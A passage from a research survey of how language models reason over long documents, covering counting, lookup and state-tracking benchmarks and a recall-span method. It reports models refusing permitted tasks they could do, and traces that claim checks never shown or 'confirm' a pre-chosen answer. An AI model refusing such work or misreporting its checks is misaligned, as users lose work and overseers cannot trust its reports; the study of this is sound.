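The limit that stopped R1 seems to have been very low. The four published entries average about 75 words, so the whole trace was probably about 2,000 tokens. R1's context window can't have been what stopped it, because it wrote traces of nearly 30,000 tokens in Marjanovic and colleagues' memory test. A cap this low would also explain why R1 did almost as badly at 8,000 tokens as at 128,000, since even the shorter documents have far more than 21 lines. If the cap was the same throughout, R1's scores on the synthetic version reflect the cap as much as the model's ability. In *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark on analysing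 collections of documents, R1 scored 74.7 at 128,000 tokens, compared with GPT-5's 82.0.

On the transcripts, R1 could answer with much less text. When asked for the second spell in an episode, it names the first spell and who cast it, names the second, quotes the lines in which the player announces it, and answers. As with the snooze-button needle, the trace gives the result of a search but shows little of the search itself. It doesn't show R1 ruling out another spell between the two.

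### What 3,000 labels cost

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the plan becomes expensive. A line in the trivia collection, with its date and user number, takes 39 tokens on average, so 3,000 lines make a document of 117,000 tokens. The cost of the trace depends on how much the model writes for each line. The token counts per line below are rough assumptions:

| What the model writes for each line | Tokens per line | Tokens for 3,000 lines |
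| --- | --- | --- |
| A number and a label | 8 | 24,000 |
| The line itself and a label | 45 | 135,000 |
| The line, a sentence or two of comparison, and a label | 70 | 210,000 |

In a context window of 200,000 tokens, the document leaves room for 83,000 more, which is enough for only the shortest of the three formats. All three fit in a window of a million tokens, but rechecking every line would double the number of tokens needed, and an output limit can stop the model long before the window is full.

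The model can save far more tokens by changing the order of its steps. Suppose the question concerns one user who wrote 60 of the 3,000 lines. Picking out those lines first and then labelling them in the most detailed format takes 4,200 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that R1 instead labels every line before deciding which ones are relevant.

A model that can run programs can also use code to do the counting. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists a score of 71.8% for a coding agent on a sample of OOLONG-synth questions and 59.2% for GPT-5 reading the full text.

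In Shan and colleagues' experiments, listing the items made counting reliable, so a model that writes less may miscount. A model with thousands of lines to judge has to either stop listing them all or exceed its reasoning budget, unless it can find a way to skip most of them.

### Does more reasoning help?

Bertsch and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in several ways. For the Qwen and Olmo families, they could compare a reasoning model with a sister model that is trained to follow instructions without a long trace:

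| Models | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 64K | Transcripts, 55K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reasoning | 59.0 | 34.5 | 31.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, instruct | 42.3 | 21.1 | 31.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 46.4 | 33.3 | 22.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruct | 29.9 | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 55.8 | 34.4 | 39.6 |

Reasoning raised both Olmo models' scores by 12 to 17 points on the synthetic documents and made little difference on the transcripts. The Qwen reasoning model scored zero on the synthetic documents at every length. It nearly always used its full limit of 256,000 tokens without giving an answer.

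Whatever the model was writing, its problem was that it didn't stop, not that its reasoning budget was too small. A document of 8,000 tokens has at most about 200 lines, and labelling each one as thoroughly as R1 did would take about 20,000 tokens. The model had room for more than ten times that.

Bertsch and colleagues could vary the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-5-nano, because OpenAI lets customers set it to low, medium or high. High effort beat low effort on short documents. Beyond 64,000 tokens there was little difference, and at 256,000 high effort did slightly worse. They suggest that more effort encourages the model to list a label for every line when the context window has room. OpenAI doesn't show the trace, so they couldn't check this.

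Only the length of each Gemini 3 Pro trace was known, not its content. Longer documents generally led to longer traces, although irrelevant text around a problem can also shorten them. Among documents of the same length, longer traces more often ended in wrong answers.

This doesn't show that Gemini's long traces caused its errors, because harder questions take more writing and give more chances to go wrong, even if the extra writing helps. For example, a question about the most common label needs one tally, while a question about the month in which one label overtook another needs two tallies for every month. Bertsch and colleagues offer difficulty as a partial explanation.

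The output limit may also contribute. If Gemini reaches its limit while still reasoning, it returns no text and the attempt scores zero. These attempts have the longest traces, so if the comparison includes them, it would link length to failure regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Bertsch and colleagues found that these empty replies became more common as the documents grew, especially from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score fell from 88.1 to 25.1 on the synthetic version but stayed among the best on the transcripts.

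To test whether the strategy fails because it needs too much text, researchers have to keep the question fixed and change the output limit. Jain and Velingker (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*. They gave it lists of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, or 128,000 tokens per list, each with a single place where five strings in a row are in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4 could write up to 128,000 tokens, and they scored the same replies under different limits. It found the right place in 62% of the lists when they counted only replies of up to 16,000 tokens, and in 92% under the full limit.

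On 30 of the 100 lists, GPT-5.4 needed more than 16,000 tokens and got the answer right. A lower limit would have turned these successes into failures, and anyone who looked only at the failures would have blamed the long traces. Copying out the whole list would have filled the entire limit, so GPT-5.4 must have narrowed the search in some other way.

Jain and Velingker scattered eight decoys through the lists, each a run of five strings in order except for one swapped pair. GPT-5.4 then found the right run in none of the lists under the 16,000-token limit, and a higher limit barely helped. When the same decoys were close to the right run, it scored 70%. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster of nearly sorted strings stands out, so the model can go to that region and compare the candidates.

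The number of items mattered more than the number of tokens. Jain and Velingker replaced the strings with shorter ones, which brought the list to 60,000 items without making it longer in tokens. Even with 128,000 tokens of output, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. This is good evidence that the way it searches doesn't scale, since neither the document's length in tokens nor the question had changed.

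Jain and Velingker had to use open-weight models to see what happens inside such traces, and these models almost never solved the alphabetical tasks. In some traces, the model gets to the right part of the list, then wavers and repeats the same line again and again. In others, it discusses a few locations and then copies large parts of the list word for word. Jain and Velingker tried several prompts to discourage the copying, but none worked.

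### Refusals

Some models refuse the task instead of running out of tokens. Bertsch and colleagues report refusals by GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Although GPT-5.2 is newer, it averaged 44.3 on the synthetic version, compared with 70.8 for GPT-5. Refusals may account for part of the gap.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to answer in Jain and Velingker's tests. One task was to find five consecutive strings that each contain certain letters. When the prompt asked for any one such sequence, Opus answered correctly for 87% of the lists and refused for the rest. When the prompt asked for every such sequence, Opus was right 99% of the time, though each list had only one, so the answer was the same. The refusals therefore had little to do with whether it could do the task. Jain and Velingker also took five questions on which Opus had run out of tokens and raised its limit from 16,000 to 64,000. On some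 it ran out again, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused.

A model's doubt that it can label every line may be correct. Even the shortest format in the table above needs 24,000 tokens for 3,000 lines, which won't fit in a budget of 16,000. In that case the model would do better to choose a plan that needs fewer tokens instead of debating whether labelling will fit, as R1 did in about a quarter of its traces.

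### Recall, state tracking and pattern learning

By 2026, tests of plain recall no longer separated the strongest models. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on recall tasks and 12 new tasks, at lengths from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly perfect recall scores at 512,000 tokens, and the better open-weight models scored above 90% at 128,000.

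Models have more room to improve on older tests that require more than recall. Gemma 4 31B scored 99.1% on recall at 128,000 tokens, 62.8% on a version of MRCR with four near-identical items, and 42.7% on GraphWalks, which requires following links through a large network. Kimi Linear scored 98.4%, 81.5% and 55.1%. The recall scores alone would make the two models look equally good at handling long text.

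Yen and colleagues' own tasks cover two other abilities. In *state tracking*, the model has to work out the final state after a long series of changes. One task has 100 tables with five cups and three balls each. The document lists many swaps, each between two cups on the same table, and the model has to work out where the three balls on one table end up. In *pattern learning*, the model has to infer a tendency from many examples, such as how a certain chess player moves, and predict the next case.

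Neither kind of answer appears in the document. The models got worse at both tasks as documents got longer, in some cases losing up to 80% of their score between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, frontier models often did no better on the cup task than random guessing. In principle, a longer document shouldn't make the cup task impossible, since a person with pencil and paper needs to remember only three positions at any time. It should even help with pattern learning, because it contains more examples.

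A variation on a task about piles of coins suggests how models handle such a series of changes. In the original task, most changes add or remove a coin and a few swap two piles. Additions and removals give the same total in any order, but the effect of a swap depends on where it comes in the sequence. When Yen and colleagues made most of the changes swaps, scores on shorter documents fell by as much as half.

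Researchers reversed the order of the buy and sell orders in a simulated market, and the scores of most models they tested changed by less than three points. They infer that models don't necessarily work through the events in order. But scores on this task are often close to those of a simple guess, and reversing the events wouldn't affect a model that guesses.

### Running out of room and oversimplifying

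Reasoning models often did worse on these tasks than their base models, the versions before the training that teaches them to follow instructions and reason. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-35B. The table gives its scores in standard deviations above or below the average for all models and lengths:

| | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State tracking, base model | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
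| State tracking, reasoning model | 0.97 | −0.23 | −0.48 | −0.93 |
| Pattern learning, base model | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Pattern learning, reasoning model | −0.44 | −0.58 | −0.67 | −1.26 |

In state tracking, the reasoning model is clearly better at 8,000 tokens but clearly worse from 16,000 on. This would fit if writing out the changes works until there are too many of them. That cannot fully explain the results in pattern learning, where the reasoning model is already worse at the shortest length. As with DeepSeek-R1 and V3, the two versions also differ in training.

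The reasoning models could write about 16,000 tokens before the answer and were told to finish within that budget. Many didn't, especially the Qwen models. Yen and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with budgets of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, on documents of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and concluded that more thinking is not enough. Recall hardly changed. On the new tasks, scores sometimes improved between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, then levelled off, and in chess the largest budget somewhat lowered scores on the 128,000-token documents.

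That conclusion holds for the budgets they tried, but the levelling off doesn't show that the models had a large enough budget. One of their failed traces, by a Qwen3.5 model on the cup task, goes through the swaps one at a time and breaks off at number 817, in the middle of a swap on table 58. It uses about 20 tokens per swap. If a swap takes up some 15 tokens in the document, a 128,000-token document has around 8,500 swaps, and going through them all would take 170,000 tokens. Doubling the budget from 16,000 to 32,000 would have got the model from a tenth of the way to a fifth, without reaching an answer in either case.

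The question was about only one of the hundred tables, though. About 85 of the 8,500 swaps concern that table, and writing them out takes 1,700 tokens, which fits easily into the smallest budget. The model ran out of tokens because of how it searched. A reader can see this fault in the first few dozen lines of the trace, long before the model reaches its limit. Bertsch and colleagues suspect the same fault in R1.

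The other trace failed for a reason unrelated to the budget. GPT-OSS-120B had to predict a movement in the price of an asset from a series of unnamed measurements, after a long list of earlier examples. In its trace, it tests whether the result is the last number in the series. It checks two examples, finds that the rule holds in both, and adopts it. Applying the rule to the new case leads it to pick option E, but the right answer was C, the option for little or no movement.

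Here the model stopped too early, with most of the document unused. A larger budget wouldn't have helped, because the model had already settled on an answer. This trace is more useful as a report than the long list of swaps, because it gives the rule and the two examples behind it, so anyone with the document can test the rule on a third example.

More careful reasoning might not have reached the right answer either. The average score on this task, over all models and lengths, was 23%, and guessing among the five options gives 20%. The trace is evidence of a bad inference, but the wrong answer is hardly evidence of anything, because nearly every model scores close to chance.

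## Counting identical items: correct answers without a matching trace

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) explains why a model that writes out its steps should, under ideal assumptions, be able to count anything perfectly. Counting is sequential, because a counter has to reach 2 before it can reach 3. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, processes all positions in a text in parallel, so it can't take a separate internal step for each item. Writing a trace lets the model take those steps one after another in the text.

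The gains that Shan and colleagues measured with city records fit this theory, but Dai and Fan found a task where written steps usually don't help. They gave models a sequence such as "a, a, a, a, a, a" and asked how many times "a" occurs. They told the models to reply with a single integer, though in thinking mode a model could write a trace first. The sequence started with one item and grew by one each time, and each model had one attempt at each length. The models had no tools and could write at most 8,192 tokens per attempt.

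### Counting capacity

A model's *counting capacity* is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The length at which the model first makes an error would be a poor measure, because the first error is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model was right again at some greater length.

Dai and Fan therefore fit a boundary to the whole series of right and wrong answers. For n tested lengths, they try every possible cut k and compute

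ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of exact answers up to the cut and after it, and p₁ and p₂ are the corresponding shares. The capacity is the cut with the highest ℓ, if p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. The cut must also beat a single accuracy for all lengths by more than ln n.

Suppose a model counts correctly at 38 of the first 40 lengths and at 3 of the next 20. A cut at 40 gives ℓ = −16.4, and a single accuracy of 41/60 gives ℓ = −37.5. The difference of 21.1 is far above ln 60 = 4.1, so if no other cut gives a higher ℓ, the capacity is 40.

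Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 in thinking mode. In nine models that Dai and Fan scanned five more times, accuracy typically fell abruptly, from 80% to 20% within 26 items, about a tenth of the capacity. A single scan can be off by 20–30%, so small differences between models mean little.

The number of identical items that models can count has grown much less than their context windows. The median was 35 items for four models from 2023 and 56 for models from 2026, while the typical window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Some newer models can count fewer items than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 can count about 620, Claude Opus 4.8 fewer than 135, and Claude Fable 5 about 317. The count also depends on the format. Claude Sonnet 4.6's limit fell from 370 items to 42 when section signs replaced the commas, although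 models mostly kept their ranking across formats.

When models count past their capacity, they often answer with a round number or miss by a round amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors. It still made this error when it had to write the number in words, for instance answering "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 items. When it had to give only the last digit, it was right 233 times out of 240, on sequences of up to 479 items. It evidently loses a whole hundred at once instead of gradually accumulating small errors. This may happen in its trace, since the model reasons before it answers.

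### Reasoning on and off

Dai and Fan compared 77 pairs of results from the same model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning left the median capacity unchanged and used a median of 224 times as many tokens. In half of the pairs, capacity changed by between −3 and +7 items.

Reasoning had large effects on some models that the median does not show. DeepSeek-V3.2 could count only 12 items without reasoning and at least 70 with it. For Gemma 4 26B, the number fell from 83 to about 40 with reasoning, because the model kept recounting in its traces until it reached the token limit.

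Sixteen of the reasoning models hit the 8,192-token limit before wrong answers set a boundary on how many items they could count. Dai and Fan reran them with four times the limit, but the median change moved only from 0 to +1 item. Eight still ran out of tokens, and seven of these began to do so on sequences of fewer than 90 items. Writing out 90 items once takes only about 300 tokens, so these seven had enough room to list the items.

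Turning reasoning off doesn't always stop a model from writing out its counting in the reply, which makes the comparison less clear. In a separate test that capped replies at 128 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 400 of 460 replies that should have been a bare integer, starting somewhere between 39 and 65 items. With room to finish, it has a capacity of at least 320, so it seems to reach the higher counts by writing, even with reasoning off. In the main test, only about 3% of all replies contained step-by-step counting or an explanation.

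### What the traces contain

To find out why the extra text helps so little, Dai and Fan retrieved stored traces from 117 measurements with reasoning on. They used a language model to help classify all 697 failed traces and the 305 successful ones near or above the model's capacity. Their classifications call for some caution, since the two labelling models used by Bertsch and colleagues gave different counts even for traces that stop mid-sentence.

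Each failed trace has one label:

| Kind of failure | What happens in the trace | Traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer decoupled from the trace | The model names a number first, and every later check agrees with it | 57 |
| | The model describes a method but shows no counting | 47 |
| The model counts its own text | It copies the sequence inaccurately and counts the copy | 26 |
| | Its numbered list runs past the true end | 96 |
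| | Its list stops at a round number | 125 |
| A real count with a slip | It gets the size of the last group wrong | 95 |
| | It applies a correct formula to a number it never measured | 56 |
| No commitment or no delivery | It keeps rechecking until it runs out of tokens | 140 |
| | It reaches an answer that never appears in the reply | 55 |

In the largest group, with 247 traces, the model writes a list that looks like a careful count of the input. It writes the items out again, often with numbers, and reports where its own list ends. A row of identical items contains no cue for when to stop. In one trace, the model counted to 1,000 and then called this "a simulation of counting to 1000". Veselka's models similarly ran past the last page of a document. Many of the round answers come from lists that end at a round number.

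In another 151 traces, the model made a real attempt to count the items but went wrong at one point. It might split the sequence into groups of ten, handle the full groups correctly and misjudge the remainder. Or it might correctly reason that the number of items is the number of commas plus one, but not count the commas.

Rechecking made the outcome worse in the 140 traces that ran out of tokens. These traces repeat nearly the same count many times, and some reach the right number and then abandon it.

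In 434 of the 697 failed traces (62%), a reader can't derive the model's answer from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces are cut off, so this isn't a count of made-up answers. But even if the 434 include every trace in which the model showed no work or failed to deliver, at least 135 remain in which it listed or counted something and gave an answer that didn't follow from it.

Longer traces were no more successful. Above capacity, the median trace had about 2,100 tokens when the answer was right, 2,700 when it was wrong, and 6,400 when there was no answer. Nearly all the traces without an answer had reached the token limit. As with Gemini 3 Pro's long traces on OOLONG, this doesn't show that length causes failure.

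### Right answers without a count

The sample includes 80 correct answers above the model's capacity, and 30 of their traces contain no completed enumeration. In one case, a model with a capacity of 132 received 198 items and answered correctly. It gave up its tally at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to check, and added, "I'll settle on 198 as my count."

Dai and Fan conclude that the model had the count available without counting in the trace. The model may also have guessed correctly by luck. A model that knows roughly how long a sequence is will sometimes guess the exact number, and a sample of correct answers leaves out the wrong guesses. Still, 198 isn't a round number, and a model choosing among 20 plausible values would be right only about once in 20 attempts.

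Experiments on six open-weight models make a silent count more plausible. When these models answered immediately, Dai and Fan could estimate the count from the internal states with a simple linear formula. In five models, the estimate from the earliest layer Dai and Fan examined still rose by 0.32 to 0.51 for each item added just beyond the model's capacity, while the estimate from the last layer fell. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also describes a gap between what models represent and what they answer.

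At least some models answer using an internal count that they formed before writing anything. Editing the states at the item positions to represent a higher or lower count moved the answer in the same direction in three of the six models and barely changed it in the other three.

If this happened in the 198 case, the tally up to 93 is a poor guide to where the answer came from. The trace still isn't deceptive, because it includes a statement that the count was unfinished and omits only the source of the number.

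### Checks that the model only describes

Other traces are more misleading. In 57 of the failed traces, the model named a number before counting and then confirmed it, sometimes by several supposedly independent methods. Agreement between these methods is weak evidence, because the same model wrote each result after writing the answer.

In 47 others, the model described its work without showing any. One model answered 36 for a sequence of 37 items and wrote, "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count," but its trace contains no working. The model's capacity was 119, so it could normally count a sequence of this length.

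*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other benchmarks. It tracks the probability of a model's eventual answer after each step of the trace and flags some steps as confabulated. Across 1,704 flagged steps in 314 traces, the answer the model had committed to never changed, and in 90% of those steps its probability moved by less than 0.001. If the models had really been checking, one would expect at least a few answers to change.

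A valid check of a correct answer also leaves it unchanged, so a flat probability alone can't show that a step did nothing. The result covers only steps that the researchers had already flagged. It doesn't apply to all rechecks, because in some counting traces a model rechecked the right number and changed it to a wrong one.

### When the visible trace is a paraphrase

Dai and Fan caution that some providers show a paraphrase of the hidden trace, so the study's labels describe only the displayed text. This matters most for findings that something is missing, because a paraphrase can leave out a list. Paraphrasing could therefore inflate the counts of traces without visible work (47), traces from which a reader can't derive the answer (434), and correct answers without an enumeration (30). The counts aren't split by provider, so the size of the effect is unknown.

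The trace about "multiple checks" may well be a summary. The only models in the catalogue with a capacity of 119 are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the trace mentions checks without giving any figures, as one would expect of a summary.

Findings based on text that appears in a trace are safer than findings based on missing text. For example, a summarizer is unlikely to invent a list that runs to 1,000. The capacities measured with reasoning on and off don't depend on the trace's wording.

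Dai and Fan's tests of open-weight models, run on their own machine, also avoid the problem. Reasoning raised the capacity of the two GPT-OSS models by 64% and 113%. In their traces, these models went through the sequence and gave regular subtotals. Reasoning lowered the capacity of Gemma 4 26B by 40%. In its traces, it listed the items, expressed doubt about the total, recounted in groups and ran out of tokens.

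### The landmark account

Dai and Fan's explanation for the failure is also why the city names mattered: a running value helps only if the model can find its place in the input again. A model that has written "Lima, Oslo, Cairo: 3" can look for Cairo in the passage and continue from there. If it has written "a, a, a: 3", it has the number but can't tell where to continue, because nothing in the text distinguishes the third "a" from the thirtieth.

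To test this, they gave three models long tasks in which each step has its own text. In a pointer chain, each line says which word points to which other word, the lines are in shuffled order, and the model has to follow the links to the end. In another task, the model applies a list of additions and subtractions to a starting value. In a third, it follows the changes of a machine with four states. The table shows how many steps the models could handle. A plus sign means that they had not collapsed at the longest length tested:

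| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting identical items | 89 | 115 | 352 |
| Pointer chain | 299 | 320+ | 320+ |
| Running total | 320+ | 320+ | 276 |
| Four-state machine | 320+ | 320+ | 320+ |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra can both follow a pointer chain for about 300 links, with each step depending on the one before, so their counting failures clearly don't come from an inability to carry out long procedures. Gemini 3.7 Flash adds little support for this conclusion, because its counting capacity was already above the 320 steps that the other tasks allowed, and it did somewhat worse on the running total.

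#### Copying without landmarks

Earlier research on copying also suggests that models find their place by content. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) showed that transformers could copy sequences longer than those they were trained on if no token occurred twice, because the token just copied then identifies the next one. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), copying failed when a duplicated stretch was too long for this kind of lookup. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) shows that frontier models still have this problem. They copy random strings almost perfectly but sometimes fail badly on long runs of one letter, stopping early or writing far too much.

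Dai and Fan saw both errors when they told two models to copy a sequence of identical items into a tool call. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exact up to 420 items, but its copies of longer sequences were 50 to 200 items short. Claude Sonnet 5 was exact up to 448 items, and beyond that its copies had up to 475 extra items.

They take this as support for the landmark account, arguing that a model can refer back to the source at every token it copies. But a row of identical items offers no landmarks for copying either. Claude Sonnet 5 copied five times as many items as it could count, so it must have some way to stop at the right point that doesn't depend on the items' content.

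*Copying Under Repetition* describes one way a model could copy identical items correctly. In its design for a small transformer, the network records each token's distance from the start of the source or the copy, then fetches the source token at the same distance. This works for an exact copy but would fail for a numbered list, because the numbers add tokens and the distances no longer match. If large models use something similar, that could explain why Claude Sonnet 5 can copy 448 items but can't number them correctly, though neither study tests this.

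#### Tracking objects

The landmark account also predicts that reasoning should help when the input contains a usable record of each step. Dai and Fan tested this with four objects in four locations and a list of swaps, such as "Swap the objects in B and C." The model had to say where one of the objects ended up. In 12 of 13 cases, reasoning increased the number of swaps models could track, by a median factor of 4.6. For the same 13 models, it increased counting capacity by a factor of 1.07.

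The factor of 4.6 is uncertain because most models with reasoning on ran out of tokens or never reached a clear limit. In the eight cases with the most usable data, the median factor was 3.0, which is still a large difference within the same models.

An intervention on Gemma 4 26B shows that the model uses its trace to reach the answer in this task. The researchers copied the model's internal states at the last swap from a run with a different history into the current run, without changing the text. They chose 39 cases in which this edit had changed the model's immediate answer to the wrong location. When they turned reasoning on and made the same edit, the model answered correctly in 38 of them. Its traces restated the starting positions and applied the swaps in order, so it could rebuild the right state from the text.

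### Distinct and identical items side by side

The landmark account fits the large gains that Shan and colleagues found, since a model can search for specific city names using targeted retrieval. It also fits the zero median change for identical items. But the two experiments differ in other ways besides whether the items have names.

Without a reasoning trace, the models in Shan and colleagues' tests were usually wrong at ten records, even in a short passage. But Qwen3-8B can count 25 identical items without reasoning and 28 with it. Identical items in a row are therefore easier to count without reasoning than distinct records scattered through essays, so reasoning has less room to improve accuracy at small counts.

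Scattering the items seems to cause much of this difficulty. When Dai and Fan mixed a repeated item with others, six open-weight models that answered immediately were right only 10–48% of the time, even though the counts were well within their capacity. A trace may help with city records partly because it collects the scattered records in one list.

The instructions also differed. Shan and colleagues told their models to reason concisely, without repeating or restarting, and to stop once they had the count, while Dai and Fan restricted only the final reply. The stricter instruction might have reduced Dai and Fan's 140 traces of endless rechecking, but it wouldn't have given the model a way to tell identical items apart.

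The object-tracking task suggests that landmarks don't have to be unique names. Four locations make only six different pairs, so each pair comes up about 50 times in a history of 300 swaps. A model can't find its place from a single line, but it usually can from several in a row. Four consecutive swaps can form 6⁴ = 1,296 different sequences, so most runs of four occur only once in such a history. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) similarly found that, in most settings, trained transformers relied on content over position once at least three tokens matched. In a row of identical items, comparing longer stretches doesn't help, because all stretches of the same length look alike.

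Even in this form, the account describes a difficulty, not a strict limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently counts hundreds of identical items in writing, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gains far more from its trace than the account suggests. Both models must keep track of their place somehow, perhaps by the same means that let Claude Sonnet 5 make exact copies.

Neither team ran a direct test, which would keep the essays, positions, counts and instructions the same and vary only whether the records name different cities or repeat one sentence. If the landmark account is right, reasoning should help much more when the records name different cities.

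## Finding a passage again after long reasoning

A model that has a city name to search for still has to go back to the document and copy the text next to it. In *RecaLLM*, Kyle Whitecross and Negin Rahimi show that several small models get much worse at this after some reasoning. They call the problem *lost in thought*.

### The same lookup with and without a sum

Whitecross and Rahimi used pairs of tasks. Each prompt contains a long table of whole numbers (the keys), each with a random ten-character string (its value). In the plain task, the prompt gives a key, such as 1837, and the model has to return the value. In the other task, the model has to work out the key first. One prompt has the equation

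(7 − 5x) − 2(x + 3) + (x + 6) + (8x + 5) = x + 52.

The left side simplifies to 2x + 12, so x = 40, and the model has to return the string next to 40. The researchers varied the number of entries so that the prompts ran from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one of them in both modes:

| Model | Key given, 4K–32K | Key from a sum, 4K–32K | Key given, 64K–128K | Key from a sum, 64K–128K |
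| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6% | 27.1% | 25.5% | 2.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1% | 32.0% | 15.8% | 2.0% |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5% | 7.7% | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.1% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 82.2% | 47.6% | 43.2% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 72.9% | 53.4% | 37.0% | 14.9% |

The models solved most of the sums at every length, so arithmetic errors don't explain the gap. Thinking mode lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 6 to 9 points on the plain lookup but raised it by about 6 points when there was a sum to solve.

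R1-Distill-Llama-8B seems to have a different problem. Even in the shorter prompts, it tried to look up the value in only 41% of the cases where it had solved the sum. It also wrote about 2,000 fewer tokens on these prompts than on the plain lookups, so extra reasoning can't explain its lower score.

### The right key with the wrong value

To find out where the lookup fails, Whitecross and Rahimi took cases in which a model had solved the sum and cut its trace where it first tried to look up the value. They then added a short text that restated the correct key and gave the start of the entry exactly as it appears in the table, so the model only had to copy the value.

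This helped less than one might expect. On the shorter prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 41% right, half its score on the plain lookup, and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode got 53%, no more than it got without the help. On the longer prompts, no model got more than 18%.

In one example with a prompt of only 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that the key was 2880. It wrote that it would scan the keys, listed more than 250 of them, wrote that it had found 2880, and gave the value as "aNdVypRo8F", but the table has a different string for that key. When the researchers supplied the key and the start of the entry, the model wrote the same wrong string and added, "Yes, there it is."

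Whitecross and Rahimi describe the value as a hallucination. But a model making up ten random characters would be unlikely to produce the same ones twice, so the string may belong to another entry. The published example omits most of the table, so readers can't check this.

A trace can give the right location and the wrong content because the model works out the key through arithmetic in the trace but has to copy the value from the table, token by token, using attention heads. In ordinary generation, nothing checks that the token after "2880," also follows "2880," in the document. If too little attention reaches the right entry, the model still has to produce some token, and any random-looking string fits the pattern. Checking only that the table has a key 2880 won't reveal that the value is wrong.

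Random strings are unusually hard to copy because they have no meaning to help, and one wrong character makes the value wrong. Models probably copy ordinary prose more accurately, but small misquotations in it are harder to notice.

It is unclear why reasoning interferes with copying. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the text a model writes while reasoning resembles the entries and acts as a distractor. The distance that reasoning adds between the entries and the answer could also matter. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) reports that attention from the answer to an important earlier step falls steadily as researchers insert neutral filler between the two. But in the longest prompts, Qwen3-8B wrote only about 460 more tokens when it had a sum to solve, less than 1% of a 64,000-token prompt.

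*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares correct and incorrect traces for the same prompts. In the incorrect traces, the early layers draw mainly on what the model has just written and very little on the question. This fits the distractor explanation, but it could also be a result of reasoning that has already gone wrong.

The order of events may also be part of the cause. When a prompt gives the key before the table, a model can pick out the right entry while it processes the table, but when the key is the result of a sum, the model typically calculates it only after processing the whole prompt.

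### Quotations that must match the text

Whitecross and Rahimi's remedy is to make misquotation impossible in marked parts of the trace, which they call recall spans. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons as usual until it needs something from the document, then produces a special token that opens a recall span.
2. Inside the span, a program compares what the model has written so far with all the earlier text and finds every place where the same sequence occurs.
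3. The model may continue only with a token that comes next at one of those places, or close the span. Every other token gets a probability of zero.
4. After closing the span, the model goes on reasoning, with the quotation now part of its recent text.

If c is the earlier text and r_1 … r_k are the tokens in the span so far, the set of permitted tokens is

A(c, r_1 … r_k) = {v : for some i, c_i … c_(i+k−1) = r_1 … r_k and c_(i+k) = v}.

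Suppose the text is "Lift A passed. Lift C failed. Lift C reopened." and each word or full stop is one token:

| Span so far | Permitted next, besides closing the span |
| --- | --- |
| (empty) | any token in the text |
| Lift | A, C |
| Lift C | failed, reopened |
| Lift C failed | full stop |

The model can't write "Lift C passed" in a span. The word "passed" occurs in the text, but never after "Lift C".

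The guarantee is incomplete because the earlier text includes the model's own trace as well as the prompt. If a model has already written a wrong value next to 2880, it can quote that mistake word for word, so a reader still has to check that a recalled passage is in the document.

A model also has to learn when to open a span. Whitecross and Rahimi had GPT-5.2 rewrite traces from six other models, replacing loose references with quotations. They gave it the relevant documents and told it to make the quotations feel like "quick glances at the text" and to remove empty remarks about scanning. This produced 1,795 examples for fine-tuning. They then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 problems, rewarding the models for quoting the right evidence as well as for the answer. A correct answer in the right format but without any relevant quotation received about 0.44 out of 1. Early in reinforcement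 learning, the models went from 20–40 recall spans per response to 5–7, while their quotations increasingly overlapped with the evidence.

The results for the two models they trained were:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum, then lookup, 4K–32K | 23.0% | 97.6% | 13.3% | 90.9% |
| Sum, then lookup, 64K–128K | 7.5% | 86.3% | 1.2% | 51.7% |
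| RULER, average | 81.8 | 92.8 | 80.9 | 87.7 |
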